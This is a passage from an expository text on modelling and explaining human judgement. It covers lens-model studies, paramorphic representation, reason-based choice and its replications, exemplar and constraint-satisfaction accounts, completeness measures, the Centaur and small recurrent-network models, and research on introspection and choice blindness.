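In the 27 tasks that used experts, the mean Rₛ was 0.83, similar to the 0.79 for novices. But C was 0.17 for experts and only 0.03 for novices, and the formula's lead in accuracy shrank to 0.01 for experts. A weighted sum therefore predicts experts' judgements about as well as novices', but it tends to leave out something useful in the experts' judgements. The 0.03 for novices is uncertain, because many laboratory studies reported no value for C and Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero in those cases.

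*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* covers 31 studies and argues that earlier syntheses did not properly correct for measurement error and may have misjudged how much the studies differ. This is a reason to treat all these averages as rough.

### The expert who disagrees with herself

An expert's inconsistency, like that of the judge who rules differently on the same bail file, limits how well any formula can match her judgements. We need to know how inconsistent she is before we call a formula bad.

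Hoffman had two judges rate the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information, then rate the same profiles again several days later. The correlation between a judge's two sets of ratings, which psychologists call the judge's reliability, was 0.876 for the first judge and 0.836 for the second.

If a judge's inconsistency is random, the highest correlation a formula can be expected to reach with one set of her ratings is the square root of her reliability. If she rated each file a thousand times, her average rating for a file would be the best prediction of her rating that anyone could make from that file. Her ratings from any single occasion would correlate with those averages at the square root of her reliability.

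The ceilings are therefore √0.876 = 0.936 for the first judge and √0.836 = 0.914 for the second. On profiles Hoffman had kept out of the fitting, the formulas reached 0.937 and 0.837. The first judge's formula has reached its ceiling, so a more complicated one could hardly predict her better. The second judge's formula falls short, and Hoffman calculates that it misses about 18% of the variance that her inconsistency cannot account for. Her ratings therefore contain some further pattern that a weighted sum does not express.

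Two people doing the same task can evidently differ in how well a simple formula explains them. The average Rₛ of 0.80 from the meta-analysis is hard to interpret by itself, because it would be the highest possible score for a judge with a reliability of 0.64.

### Are experts more complicated than a weighted sum?

Many experts would say that their judgements depend on interactions between cues. Psychologists call such judgements configural. Meehl chose the MMPI task because clinicians believed that the pattern of a profile matters more than any single score.

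Hoffman tested the belief on a counselling psychologist he calls Psychologist D. D rated people's sociability from eight personality scores and described his method in an interview. For example, he said that he looked at the scores for change and affiliation as a pair, and that they made no difference unless both were very high or both very low. Hoffman built a formula from this description, multiplying paired scores together and giving extra weight to extreme values. Its results correlated with D's ratings at 0.88, compared with 0.91 for a plain weighted sum. Hoffman warned against drawing conclusions from a sample of one.

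Paul Hoffman, Paul Slovic and Leonard Rorer looked for interactions more systematically in 1968. They asked radiologists to judge how likely a stomach ulcer was to be malignant, given various combinations of X-ray signs. Because the researchers chose the combinations, they could vary the signs independently, which is rarely possible with real patients. An analysis of variance could then separate the effects of individual signs from those of interactions. The radiologists' judgements showed some interactions, but adding up the separate effects of the signs accounted for most of the variation.

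A researcher can also miss an interaction by trying the wrong formula. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* reanalysed Meehl's data using formulas that include a profile's scatter, meaning how far apart its scores are. These formulas fitted the clinicians' judgements better than the weighted sum did, so the clinicians were not simply mistaken in believing that they respond to patterns.

The deeper problem is that weighted sums fit well even when the true rule is all interaction. The simplified loan model grants a loan only if income is high *and* debt is low. Write 1 for a granted loan and 0 for a refusal, and let all four types of applicant be equally common. The best weighted sum is then

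−0.25 + 0.5 × (high income) + 0.5 × (low debt),

where each bracket is 1 if the description is true and 0 if it isn't. The four types score −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. These scores correlate with the decisions at 0.82, slightly above the average Rₛ in Karelaia and Hogarth's collection. If we count every score above 0.5 as an approval, the formula gets every decision right. Anyone who concluded from this that income and debt contribute independently to the decision would be wrong, since the two interact.

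Goldberg describes a similar result from a 1961 experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, who trained people to judge 180 combinations of size, shape and colour by a deliberately configural rule. By the end of the training, one person's judgements correlated with the correct answers at 0.84. A weighted sum fitted to that person's judgements reached 0.89, even though the rule itself was not a weighted sum.

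### Predicting a judge without describing her

Hoffman argued that even a formula that predicted a judge perfectly would not show that anyone had discovered her mental process. His example is a judge whose ratings fit the formula √(X² + Y² + 2XY), where X and Y are two positive cues. This formula equals X + Y, so no one could tell from the ratings which formula the judge is "using".

He called such formulas *paramorphic*, a word he took from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate. That chemical formula is correct and useful, but the two crystals have different structures, which only tests other than chemical analysis reveal. Similarly, a captured policy can describe an expert's judgements correctly without establishing how the expert reached them.

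Hoffman didn't find this troubling, because he thought good prediction was enough for scientific purposes. It is enough for a surrogate model, but the objection is serious for anyone who wants a mechanistic explanation.

Two rules can also describe very different processes without being equivalent. Suppose a magistrate deciding whether to grant bail has five yes-or-no facts about each defendant. Two are whether the prosecution opposes bail and whether an earlier court refused it. The other three are minor warning signs: a missed hearing, no fixed address and a serious charge.

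One magistrate decides whether to grant bail by adding up points. Opposition from the prosecution counts 3, an earlier court's refusal counts 3, and each minor sign counts 1. She refuses bail if the total is 3 or more. Her colleague checks one cue at a time. If the prosecution opposes bail, he refuses it without checking anything else. Otherwise he checks whether an earlier court refused bail. If it did, he refuses too, and if not, he grants bail without looking at the minor signs.

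| Prosecution opposes | Earlier court refused | Minor signs | Points | Adding points | One cue at a time | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | 0 to 3 | 3 to 9 | Refuse | Refuse | 16 |
| No | Yes | 0 to 3 | 3 to 6 | Refuse | Refuse | 8 |
| No | No | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | Grant | Grant | 7 |
| No | No | 3 | 3 | Refuse | Grant | 1 |

The two magistrates agree on 31 of the 32 possible combinations. In real files they would probably agree more often, because the prosecution will usually oppose bail for a defendant with all three minor signs.

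Human inconsistency makes them even harder to tell apart. Suppose the disputed combination appears in one file out of a hundred, and the second magistrate departs from his own rule at random in one out of ten. Over 500 files, his true rule would match about 450 of his decisions, and the points formula would match about 446. A difference of four files is weak evidence about which one he follows.

Yet the difference matters to defendants. Suppose a defendant has all three minor signs, the prosecution opposes bail, and no earlier court has refused it. If the prosecution withdrew its objection, the second magistrate would release him but the first would still refuse, so a lawyer who relied on the wrong formula would give him bad advice.

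In a 2003 study of bail hearings in London courts, Mandeep Dhami compared both kinds of rule on real decisions. A rule that checked a few cues in order, and stopped at the first one that pointed towards a restrictive decision, predicted the magistrates' decisions better than a formula that weighed and added up many cues. The better rule's cues were mostly what other people had already asked for or decided, such as the prosecution's request and an earlier court's decision. This is uncomfortable because we expect magistrates to weigh up the whole case themselves.

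Her study shows that the weighted sum isn't always the best short description of an expert's judgements. But Hoffman's objection also applies to the winning rule, because a magistrate might consider everything in the file and still nearly always agree with the prosecution.

To learn more about how a magistrate reaches a decision, we need other kinds of evidence. We could test magistrates on invented case files with the rare combinations of facts on which the candidate rules disagree, or record which pages a magistrate opens and in what order. If he never opens the page with the defendant's address, he cannot be weighing it.

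An expert may not use the same process for every case. Brunswik thought that people swap one cue for another when the two carry similar information, so an interviewer might judge one applicant by school grades and the next by a reference. Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that a single set of weights for all cases can't capture this.

### The cues nobody coded

So far we have assumed that the researcher knows what information the expert is using. This is easy to arrange in a laboratory, where the researcher supplies the cues. Elsewhere, experts often have to find the cues themselves. In Karelaia and Hogarth's collection, C averaged 0.13 when judges had to find or infer the cues, compared with 0.03 when they were given them. Karelaia and Hogarth take the higher average as a sign that the judges relied on information the investigators had left out.

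One way to reduce this risk is to ask the experts what they see in each case and use their answers as cues. But the answers may depend on the judgement they are supposed to explain. *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology* describes an experiment in which radiologists examined ambiguous chest films together with invented clinical histories. Some histories suggested bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways, and others suggested that the patient was normal. The histories changed the diagnoses, which is reasonable, but they also changed which features the radiologists reported on the films. The accuracy of a formula that predicts diagnoses from reported features would therefore overstate how well those features explain the diagnoses, because the features reported depend partly on the diagnosis.

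In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan trained a neural network to predict whether American judges would detain defendants before trial, using the defendants' mug shots rather than a list of cues. The photographs contained information about the judges' decisions that the usual facts about a case did not. But the network did not yet explain those decisions, because it was opaque too.

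To find out what the network had picked up, the researchers generated artificial faces and altered them step by step to raise or lower the predicted chance of detention. They then showed people pairs of these faces and asked what the difference was. People noticed that some faces looked better groomed. After accounting for grooming, the researchers repeated the procedure and found a second feature, how full or heavy the face was. Defendants who looked well groomed or heavy-faced were less likely to be detained.

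This shows how much a captured policy depends on which variables the researcher starts with. A regression of the same judges' decisions on charge, age and criminal record could not have given any weight to grooming, however many decisions it included. The finding doesn't prove that judges respond to grooming itself, since a well-groomed defendant may also speak or dress differently in court, and the judge may be reacting to that.

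## Is there one model of how people choose and reason?

A formula fitted to one radiologist or one magistrate covers one person and one kind of case. Psychologists and economists have also looked for a model of how people in general choose and reason, which would be a much broader global explanation. So far no model is both general and short. The short ones cover a single kind of task, such as pricing a gamble, and those that cover many tasks are neural networks too large for anyone to read.

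The obvious candidate for a general model is again a weighted sum. Perhaps people give each good or bad feature of an option its own weight, add them up, and choose the option with the highest total. This works only if the weights stay the same across situations or change in a way we can describe.

### The parent who wins and loses custody

*Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) reports an experiment in which 170 people imagined serving on the jury in a custody case. Parent A had average income, health and working hours, a reasonable rapport with the child and a fairly stable social life. Parent B had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but also minor health problems, a lot of work-related travel and an extremely active social life. Half said which parent they would award sole custody to, and the other half said which parent they would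 deny it to. Most people in each group chose Parent B, with 64% of the first group awarding custody to B and 55% of the second denying it to B.

If people simply compared a total for each parent, anyone who would award custody to B would deny it to A, so the percentage who awarded custody to B and the percentage who denied it to B would add up to about 100. Instead, they add up to 119. Each person answered only one question, so no one contradicted herself. But if the two groups were alike, at least 19% of people would have picked Parent B whichever question they got.

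Shafir and colleagues explain this by saying that people look for reasons that suit the question. They look for strengths when they have to award custody and for weaknesses when they have to deny it, and Parent B has more of both.

This fits the holists' view that a reason's weight changes with the context, but it doesn't rule out a formula. Suppose Parent A's features all count for zero, while Parent B's strengths add up to 5 and B's weaknesses to −5. Now let strengths count 20% more when people award custody, and weaknesses 20% more when they deny it. B scores 6 − 5 = 1 for awarding and 5 − 6 = −1 for denying, so B gets picked both times. The formula is one short clause longer, and it must now include how the question is asked as an input.

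The truth of the clause is less certain. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, gave the custody problem to a much larger international sample. They found a small effect in the opposite direction, according to FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, a record of replications. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, then repeated all eight of Shafir's problems of this kind with 1,026 people. Two problems gave results similar to the originals, two gave opposite results, and four, including the custody problem, showed no effect.

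In *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, Shafir and Cheek (2024) reply that the features have changed meaning. They asked people to rate each feature from −5 to 5. "Average working hours" scored 2.03 and "relatively stable social life" scored 2.62, so Parent A was no longer neutral. When Shafir and Cheek rewrote the descriptions to restore the balance, the effect came back.

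| Version of the custody problem | Participants | Award to B | Deny to B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, 1993 | 170 | 64% | 55% | 119% |
| Original wording, 2021 | 1,026 | 54.3% | 47.5% | 101.8% |
| New features, 2024 | 552 | 71% | 57% | 128% |
| B's original features, new Parent A, 2024 | 564 | 67% | 52% | 119% |

The reply is reasonable, but the ratings from the 1990s no longer exist, so nobody can check how far opinions have moved.

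A rival explanation, the accentuation hypothesis, is that people feel a greater need to justify a choice than a rejection, so they give *every* difference between the options more weight when they choose. The better option then wins by a larger margin. Chandrashekar and colleagues found this pattern in two of their problems. In one, 85% chose a particular lottery, but only 67% kept it when asked to give one up. In the other, 91% voted for the plainer of two political candidates, but only 71% spared him when asked to vote against one. *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility* (2024), a commentary on the dispute, argues for the accentuation hypothesis.

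Accentuation alone can't easily explain why most people would award custody to a parent and most would also deny it to the same parent, because magnifying a difference doesn't reverse it. But of the three results in the table where a majority denied custody to B, only the 57% is clearly above half, given the number of respondents. Both effects may well exist, in which case the general formula needs both clauses and a way to specify how strong each one is in a given problem.

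### Evidence that moves with the verdict

A weighted sum also assumes that the evidence comes first and the judgement follows from it. Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001), in *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, tested this on students who judged an invented libel case. A software company called Quest was suing an investor, Smith, whose message on an internet bulletin board had supposedly ruined the company. The two sides disagreed on six points, such as whether the message was true and whether the internet is more like a newspaper or a telephone system.

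Before the students heard of the case, they rated statements about each of the six points in unrelated settings. They rated them again after reading the case, with instructions to put off deciding, and a third time after giving a verdict. The researchers turned the ratings into scores from −5 (against Quest) to 5 (for Quest).

Verdicts split almost evenly. In the first experiment, with 47 students in the analysis, those who eventually found for Quest started out 0.80 points more favourable to it than those who found for Smith. The gap grew to 2.23 points after they read the case and 2.55 after they gave their verdicts, so most of the change came before anyone gave a final verdict. At the start, a student's view on free speech had little to do with her view on what had caused the company's collapse, but by the second test students who favoured Quest on one point tended to favour it on the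 others.

The students did not need to be making a decision for this to happen. In a second experiment 120 students thought that they were only memorizing the arguments, and the gap still grew from 0.77 to 2.18 before anyone mentioned a verdict. Read, Snow and Simon (2003), in *Constraint Satisfaction Processes in Social Reasoning*, found the same pattern among 334 people who judged a murder case online. Even general beliefs shifted, such as how reliable eyewitnesses usually are. (In their other study, about whether a couple would marry, views of the facts shifted but general beliefs did not.)

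So people's ratings of the evidence, like the features that radiologists report, partly reflect the judgement that a formula would use them to predict.

Simon and colleagues favour a mechanism called constraint satisfaction. Each argument and each verdict is a node in a network. Nodes that fit together strengthen each other and nodes that conflict weaken each other until the network stops changing. An earlier experiment by Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon supports the idea that arguments and verdicts influence each other. When they made one point more favourable to one side, people's ratings of the other points also shifted, although those points were largely or entirely unrelated to it.

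The mechanism is easy to describe, but its results can be hard to predict. As a crude illustration, suppose a juror's support for Quest runs from −1 to 1, and each round of thinking doubles it until it reaches the limit. A juror who starts at 0.1 goes to 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and then 1, while one who starts at −0.1 ends at −1. Two jurors with nearly identical first impressions become confident opponents, and we could predict their verdicts only by measuring those impressions very precisely. The third experiment by Simon and colleagues, with 157 students, found something similar. The future supporters of Quest and Smith did not differ reliably at the start, but they were 2.03 points apart after reading the case, and 91% later reported at least moderate confidence in their verdict.

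### Judging by rule and judging by resemblance

People may make some judgements by recalling similar cases rather than weighing features. A panel member reading a new application might remember similar applicants and expect a similar result. Psychologists call the remembered cases exemplars, and they contrast this process with judgement by rule, in which people work out how much each cue matters and combine the cues.

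In a simple version, the panel member's estimate is an average of the ratings she gave to past applicants, with more weight on those who resemble the new one. Suppose that each feature on which two applicants differ cuts the weight to a fifth. She remembers three people. One differs from the new applicant in a single feature and got an 8, another differs in two features and got a 4, and the last differs in three and got a 2. Their weights are 0.2, 0.04 and 0.008, so her estimate is

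(0.2 × 8 + 0.04 × 4 + 0.008 × 2) / (0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008) = 7.2.

Now she remembers a fourth person, who had exactly the same features as the new applicant and got a 3. That memory has a weight of 1, and the estimate falls to 3.8.

We can state the mechanism in two sentences. It stayed the same between the two calculations, but the panel member's decision policy changed because it depends on everything she remembers. To state the policy in full, we would have to list all the applicants in her memory with their features and ratings. The list would be much shorter than a table of every possible applicant, but a new applicant wouldn't learn from it what she looks for.

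Which process people use depends partly on the task. In a typical experiment, they learn to estimate how poisonous invented bugs are from the length of their legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on their backs. When the poison is a weighted sum of these features, people tend to discover the rule. When the features multiply, so that the effect of long legs depends on the wings, people more often rely on memory. Giving them a second task at the same time also makes them more likely to rely on memory, presumably because testing rules takes effort.

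Researchers can tell whether people are applying a rule or averaging remembered values by showing them a bug more extreme than any they have seen. Only a rule can give it an estimate above every remembered value, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. On ordinary bugs the two processes often give nearly the same answers, so a weighted sum can fit the judgements of someone who isn't using one. A model that covers both kinds of judgement also needs each person's memories and a part that specifies when people switch.

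### Sixty-four syllogisms

We might expect more agreement about deductive reasoning, where the problems are few and the right answers are known. A syllogism has two premises, and each takes one of four forms: all, some, none, or some are not. The terms can appear in four arrangements, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 pairs of premises. Here is one of them:

*All of the artists are beekeepers. Some of the beekeepers are chemists.*

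Many people conclude that some of the artists are chemists, but nothing follows about artists and chemists, because the beekeepers who are chemists may not be artists.

Theories differ on how people reach this answer. According to one of the oldest, the "atmosphere" of the premises sways people, so "some" in a premise inclines them toward a conclusion with "some". According to the theory of mental models, people imagine a few individuals who fit the premises, perhaps an artist who keeps bees and is also a chemist, and draw the conclusion from this picture. They get the problem wrong if they don't look for another picture that also fits the premises. In other theories, people use rules of inference like those in a logic textbook.

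Atmosphere and mental models predict the same mistake here, so this syllogism can't decide between them, but other problems can. For example, the atmosphere theory always predicts some conclusion, whereas people often answer that nothing follows. In 2012, Sangeet Khemlani and Philip Johnson-Laird compared the existing theories with the results of several experiments and concluded that none was adequate, even though there are only 64 problems and psychologists have studied them for about a century. Their conclusion is more credible because Johnson-Laird is mainly responsible for the mental model theory.

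The theories also mostly predict how often a *group* gives each answer. Suppose that 50% of people give one answer to a syllogism, 30% give another and 20% say that nothing follows. A theory could predict these percentages perfectly without predicting what any particular person will say. If it makes the same prediction for everyone, it can be right at most half the time. To do better, it must use information about the individual, such as their answers to other syllogisms.

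Nicolas Riesterer, Daniel Brand and Marco Ragni have argued this point further in later work. They test models on predicting each person's answers one at a time, and compare the models with the simple method of always predicting the most popular answer. The established theories generally did worse than that method, which contains no theory of reasoning. As with Goldberg's clinicians, a good model of the average may describe few individuals.

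### How complete is a theory?

To say how far a theory falls short, we need to know how well any theory could do. People differ and change their minds, so even the best theory will make errors. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define a measure that allows for this:

completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − best achievable error).

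The naive error is the error of a crude prediction method, and the best achievable error is the error left after making the best possible prediction for every combination of features. A theory that predicts no better than the crude method scores 0, and one that captures everything predictable scores 1.

For example, we ask three people what guaranteed amount of money they would consider as good as each of two lottery tickets. One ticket gives a 50% chance of £20, and they say £6, £8 and £10. The other gives a 10% chance of £20, and they say £2, £3 and £4. The error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the answer.

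- The naive method predicts that people value a ticket at its average payout, which is £10 for the first ticket and £2 for the second. Its error is 4.17.
- The best prediction for each ticket is the average answer, £8 and £3. The error is still 1.67, because the three people disagree.
- Suppose a theory predicts £8.50 and £2.50. Its error is 1.92.

The theory's completeness is (4.17 − 1.92) / (4.17 − 1.67) = 0.90. A better theory that uses the same information could avoid hardly any of this theory's error, even though the error looks large.

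Real theories vary widely on this measure. Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, is one of the best-known theories of risky choice. It adjusts both the amounts of money and the probabilities, so that a small chance of winning, for example, can count for more than it should. Fudenberg and colleagues found that it was 95% complete for people's valuations of lotteries, but that the best model of how people go wrong when they try to produce random sequences of coin flips was only 24% complete.

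Fudenberg and colleagues find the best achievable error with a lookup table that records the best prediction for every combination of features in the data. The coin flips have seven yes-or-no features, so the table has 2^7 = 128 rows. It predicts people's mistakes far better than any of the theories, and it scores 100% by definition, because the measure ignores the table's length.

Completeness also depends on which features we allow as predictors. In the lottery example, suppose one person always gives the lowest answer and another always gives the highest. If we know who is answering, we can predict every answer exactly, so the best achievable error drops to zero. The same theory's completeness is then (4.17 − 1.92) / 4.17 = 0.54. A theory can therefore be nearly complete in explaining how answers differ between lotteries but miss most of how they differ between people.

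A theory may also score highly because it is flexible. A theory with adjustable numbers can fit many patterns of behaviour, including some that no one has ever shown. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore proposes a companion measure, restrictiveness, which is high when a theory fits made-up behaviour badly.

Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, tests how well theories predict people's valuations of lotteries when the theories' parameters are taken from earlier studies rather than fitted to the data. Prospect theory keeps 66% of the completeness it had after fitting. Expected utility theory, which adjusts the amounts of money but not the probabilities, keeps 85%. Disappointment aversion, which assumes people dislike outcomes that fall short of what they expected, keeps only 3%.

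Einsiedler also finds that the formulas alone rule out little conceivable behaviour, and that most of the constraint comes from numbers supplied by earlier studies. "People follow prospect theory" is therefore a rather empty global explanation without those numbers, which fit choices about gains better than choices about losses.

### Models learned from many choices

A neural network can replace a lookup table when there are too many possible cases to list. Joshua Peterson and colleagues did this for risky choice in 2021. They collected people's decisions on a far larger set of gambles than earlier studies had used, and trained a series of networks on those decisions. Some networks had to keep the form of a classical theory and could learn only its details, such as how much an extra pound is worth, while others had more freedom.

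With enough data, the freer networks predicted better. It helped to let the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble on offer, which the classical theories do not allow. The researchers then looked for a more readable model that predicted nearly as well. They arrived at a mixture in which people seem to apply different versions of a classical theory to different problems, and a network sets how much each version counts. We can read the versions as curves on a graph, but the network that mixes them is harder to put into words, so the model explains part of the policy but only predicts the rest.

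Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025, covers much more than gambles. They took Meta's language model Llama and trained it further on Psych-101, a large collection of psychology experiments written out as text. Given the instructions and a participant's choices so far, Centaur predicts the next choice. It predicted new participants' choices better than existing psychological models did. It also did well when the researchers changed a task's story or structure, and on kinds of task missing from its training.

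Centaur's predictions are impressive, but critics object to Binz and colleagues' description of it as a model of human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. The paper adds that the same method could model data from any domain of behaviour, including data that humans did not produce. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes the related objection that a system that thinks and one that doesn't may get the same score if we compare only their outputs. It also argues that Centaur's proponents take for granted functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its role rather than by what it is made of.

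Even functionalists should hesitate here, because the role of a mental state includes its connections to other mental states. Matching outputs don't determine those connections, just as they didn't with the three loan programs.

Centaur fails as a global explanation of people for the simpler reason that its billions of weights make it far too long. But it is much easier to question than a person. We could give it any number of invented custody cases and look for patterns in its answers. Those patterns would describe Centaur, so we would have to check whether they also hold for people.

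Binz and colleagues used Centaur in roughly this way. For a task in which people choose between two products on the basis of expert ratings, they looked for choices that Centaur predicted and a simple model missed. They used these choices to revise the simple model so that it mixed two rules of thumb instead of switching between them. The revised model predicted about as well as Centaur on that task, and a person can read it. It is a regional explanation, found with the help of Centaur, which is not itself an explanation.

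### Networks small enough to read

Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar, also in *Nature* in 2025, went to the opposite extreme by fitting recurrent networks with only a handful of units to the choices of individual humans and animals. A recurrent network carries some information forward from one choice to the next. Their tasks were mostly of one type, in which the subject chooses repeatedly between a few options and learns from the rewards.

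The classical model of such learning has one short rule. After each choice, the value of the chosen option moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the reward:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value).

If α is 0.2, the old value is 0.5 and the reward is 1, the new value is 0.6. On a graph of the change in value against the old value, this rule is a straight line.

A network with a single unit also carries forward just one number, so researchers can draw the same graph for it. But they don't have to assume the line is straight, because the network learns its shape from the subject's choices. If the line bends, the subject learns faster from some starting points than from others. Ji-An and colleagues found that subjects departed from the classical rule in this way, and their networks usually predicted choices better than classical models that carry forward just as many numbers.

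These networks come closer to a mechanistic explanation than Centaur does, because they provide a specific hypothesis about which quantities a subject tracks and how the subject updates them. Hoffman's warning still applies, since a different process inside the subject could produce the same choices. But the hypothesis can be tested, for instance by looking for a brain signal that rises and falls with the value the network computes.

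The method's graphs are readable because the tasks are narrow. One or two numbers may be enough to summarize what an animal has learned about two levers, but they probably could not summarize what a juror has understood about a libel case. Each network also describes only one subject on one task, so a hundred people on ten tasks would need a thousand graphs, and someone would still have to work out what the graphs have in common.

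## Can people or language models state the rules they decide by?

Fitting a model to someone's decisions takes many examples and some mathematics. Asking the person how they decide would be quicker. If a member of a hiring panel can tell us how much weight she gives a doctorate compared with years in industry, and she is right, we have a global explanation of her hiring decisions without fitting a model.

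Psychologists have distrusted people's explanations of their own decisions since the 1970s, but most of their evidence comes from asking people to explain a single choice. People do considerably better when they describe how they made many similar choices. They can often say how much each feature on a list mattered to them, but they are bad at naming influences they had no reason to suspect. Language models seem to have the same weakness.

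### The case against asking

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argue that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In an example they borrow from memory research, you can immediately give your mother's maiden name, but if asked how you came up with it, you can only say that it just came to you. Nisbett and Wilson think judging and choosing are much the same, except that people have an explanation ready, naming whatever would plausibly cause a choice like theirs. An outsider could often name the same cause, and both will be right whenever the real cause is conspicuous and sounds like a sensible reason.

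Much of their evidence comes from experiments that other psychologists had run for other purposes. In one from 1969, Philip Zimbardo and colleagues gave people painful electric shocks during a learning task, then asked them to repeat it. They told some people that the research was very important, and others only that the experimenter was curious about what would happen. The people given the weaker reason learned better the second time, and their skin reacted less to the shocks, presumably because they had convinced themselves that the shocks weren't so bad. Yet they did not describe the shocks as significantly less painful than the other group did.

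In another experiment, by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, people wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had a free choice about whether to write the essay moved towards the view in it. When the researchers asked these people what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion, unaware that they had changed their minds.

In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known experiment, shoppers compared identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, thinking the pairs were different. They tended to pick the pair furthest to the right. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly, nearly all denied that position had mattered. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who cite this experiment as proof that introspection is untrustworthy misidentify what introspection is supposed to tell us about.

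It is somewhat odd to expect the shoppers to know that position affected their choices, because the effect shows up only when we count many shoppers' choices. The jurors in the custody experiment each answered one question, so none could observe how the other wording would have affected her judgement. To report an influence like this, a person has to know what she would have chosen in circumstances she never met. But someone who could give a global explanation of her choices would know that, so the stocking experiment is still some evidence against global self-reports.

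### Defending a choice you didn't make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch people giving false reasons for their choices. Each of their 120 participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive. After some of these choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked why they had picked it. In three of the 15 trials, he used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had not chosen before asking.

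Of the 354 swaps analyzed, participants noticed 13% at the time, and no more than 26% even when the researchers counted every later sign of suspicion. Even with unlimited time to choose and clearly different faces, participants noticed no more than 27% of swaps at the time.

In the other cases, participants generally explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the explanations of genuine choices. Some referred to features that only the rejected face had, so they can't have described the original choice. But a few participants held a photograph of a solemn woman and said they had chosen her because she smiled, which was presumably a true report about the other photograph.

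Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness. They suggest that people may also make up many of the reasons they give for genuine choices, since nobody could tell the two sets of explanations apart. That would be a large step from this experiment, because someone who invents a reason after being tricked may still give true reasons for her genuine choices.

It is also unclear how many of the swaps participants failed to notice. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) suspected that people notice more swaps than they mention. In their first experiment, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two colour photographs on a computer. In 8 of the 30 trials, the computer then displayed the wrong photograph for five seconds, and the participant had to explain the choice.

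Participants objected to 56% of the swaps immediately. After the researchers revealed the trick and showed them all the pairs, they identified 84% of the swaps, including 83% of those they had not objected to earlier. Their pupils also widened more at a wrong photograph than at a right one, even when they said nothing. Ten people never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment.

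This doesn't show that the participants in 2005 noticed too, because they faced a convincing magic trick rather than a computer that might have malfunctioned. People may also have worked out some of the swaps afterwards. If you remember having to praise a photograph that you don't much like, you can guess that you didn't choose it. The pupil data are harder to explain this way.

Still, eight of the ten silent participants said that they had given reasons for choosing the wrong photograph. If Grassi and colleagues are right, these people knew which picture they had chosen and defended the other one anyway. That would be evidence in favor of introspection, but anyone who relied on the reasons they gave would still have a false explanation of their choice.

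### A hundred choices between homes

None of these experiments tests whether people can describe their decision policy. A judge who is wrong about why she refused bail to one defendant may still be right that missed hearings influence her bail decisions most overall.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested people's descriptions of how they decide. They recruited 300 Americans for each main study and had each person make 100 choices between two homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as its size, the quality of its kitchen and the amount of traffic nearby. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute. They also read descriptions of three common shortcuts and said whether they had used them. In another study, participants chose between real films instead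 and had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen.

The researchers inferred from the 100 choices how each person had decided, and compared this with what the person said. Some earlier studies had assumed that everyone adds up weighted attributes, and Morris and colleagues think this made people look less self-aware than they are. Their models also allow for people who decide on one attribute alone, people who count several attributes equally, and people who consider which home is better on an attribute but ignore by how much.

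These shortcuts matter because people with the same priorities can make different choices. A woman choosing between two homes might give size a weight of 0.5, the kitchen 0.4 and quiet 0.3. On scales from 0 to 1, home A scores 0.8 for size, 0.3 for its kitchen and 0.4 for quiet. Home B scores 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6.

- If she adds up the weighted scores, A gets 0.40 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.64 and B gets 0.15 + 0.28 + 0.18 = 0.61, so she takes A.
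- If she looks only at size, she also takes A.
- If she counts all three attributes equally, A gets 1.5 and B gets 1.6, so she takes B.
- If she keeps her weights but notes only which home is better on each attribute, A gets 0.5 for size, B gets 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 for the other two, and she takes B.

To explain a participant's choices as a whole, we need to know her method for deciding as well as the weights she uses. Only about 40% of participants added up weighted scores in full.

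The correlations in the table compare the nine weights a participant stated with the nine that best fitted her choices, averaged over participants. There were six possible methods, so someone who guessed would get the whole method right 17% of the time.

| Choices | Correlation, everyone | Correlation, without people who used one attribute | Whole method right | Correlation, observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
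| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 35% | about 0.63 |
| Homes, new pairs for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | 36% | not tested |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 47% | about 0.32 |

Participants were therefore good at stating their weights but much less good at stating their method. Experts underestimated how well participants would state their weights. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and the average prediction was 0.44. The highest was 0.80, given by three of them. Senior faculty were the least accurate, with an average prediction of 0.32. The experts also predicted that 36% of participants would state their method correctly, which was almost exactly right.

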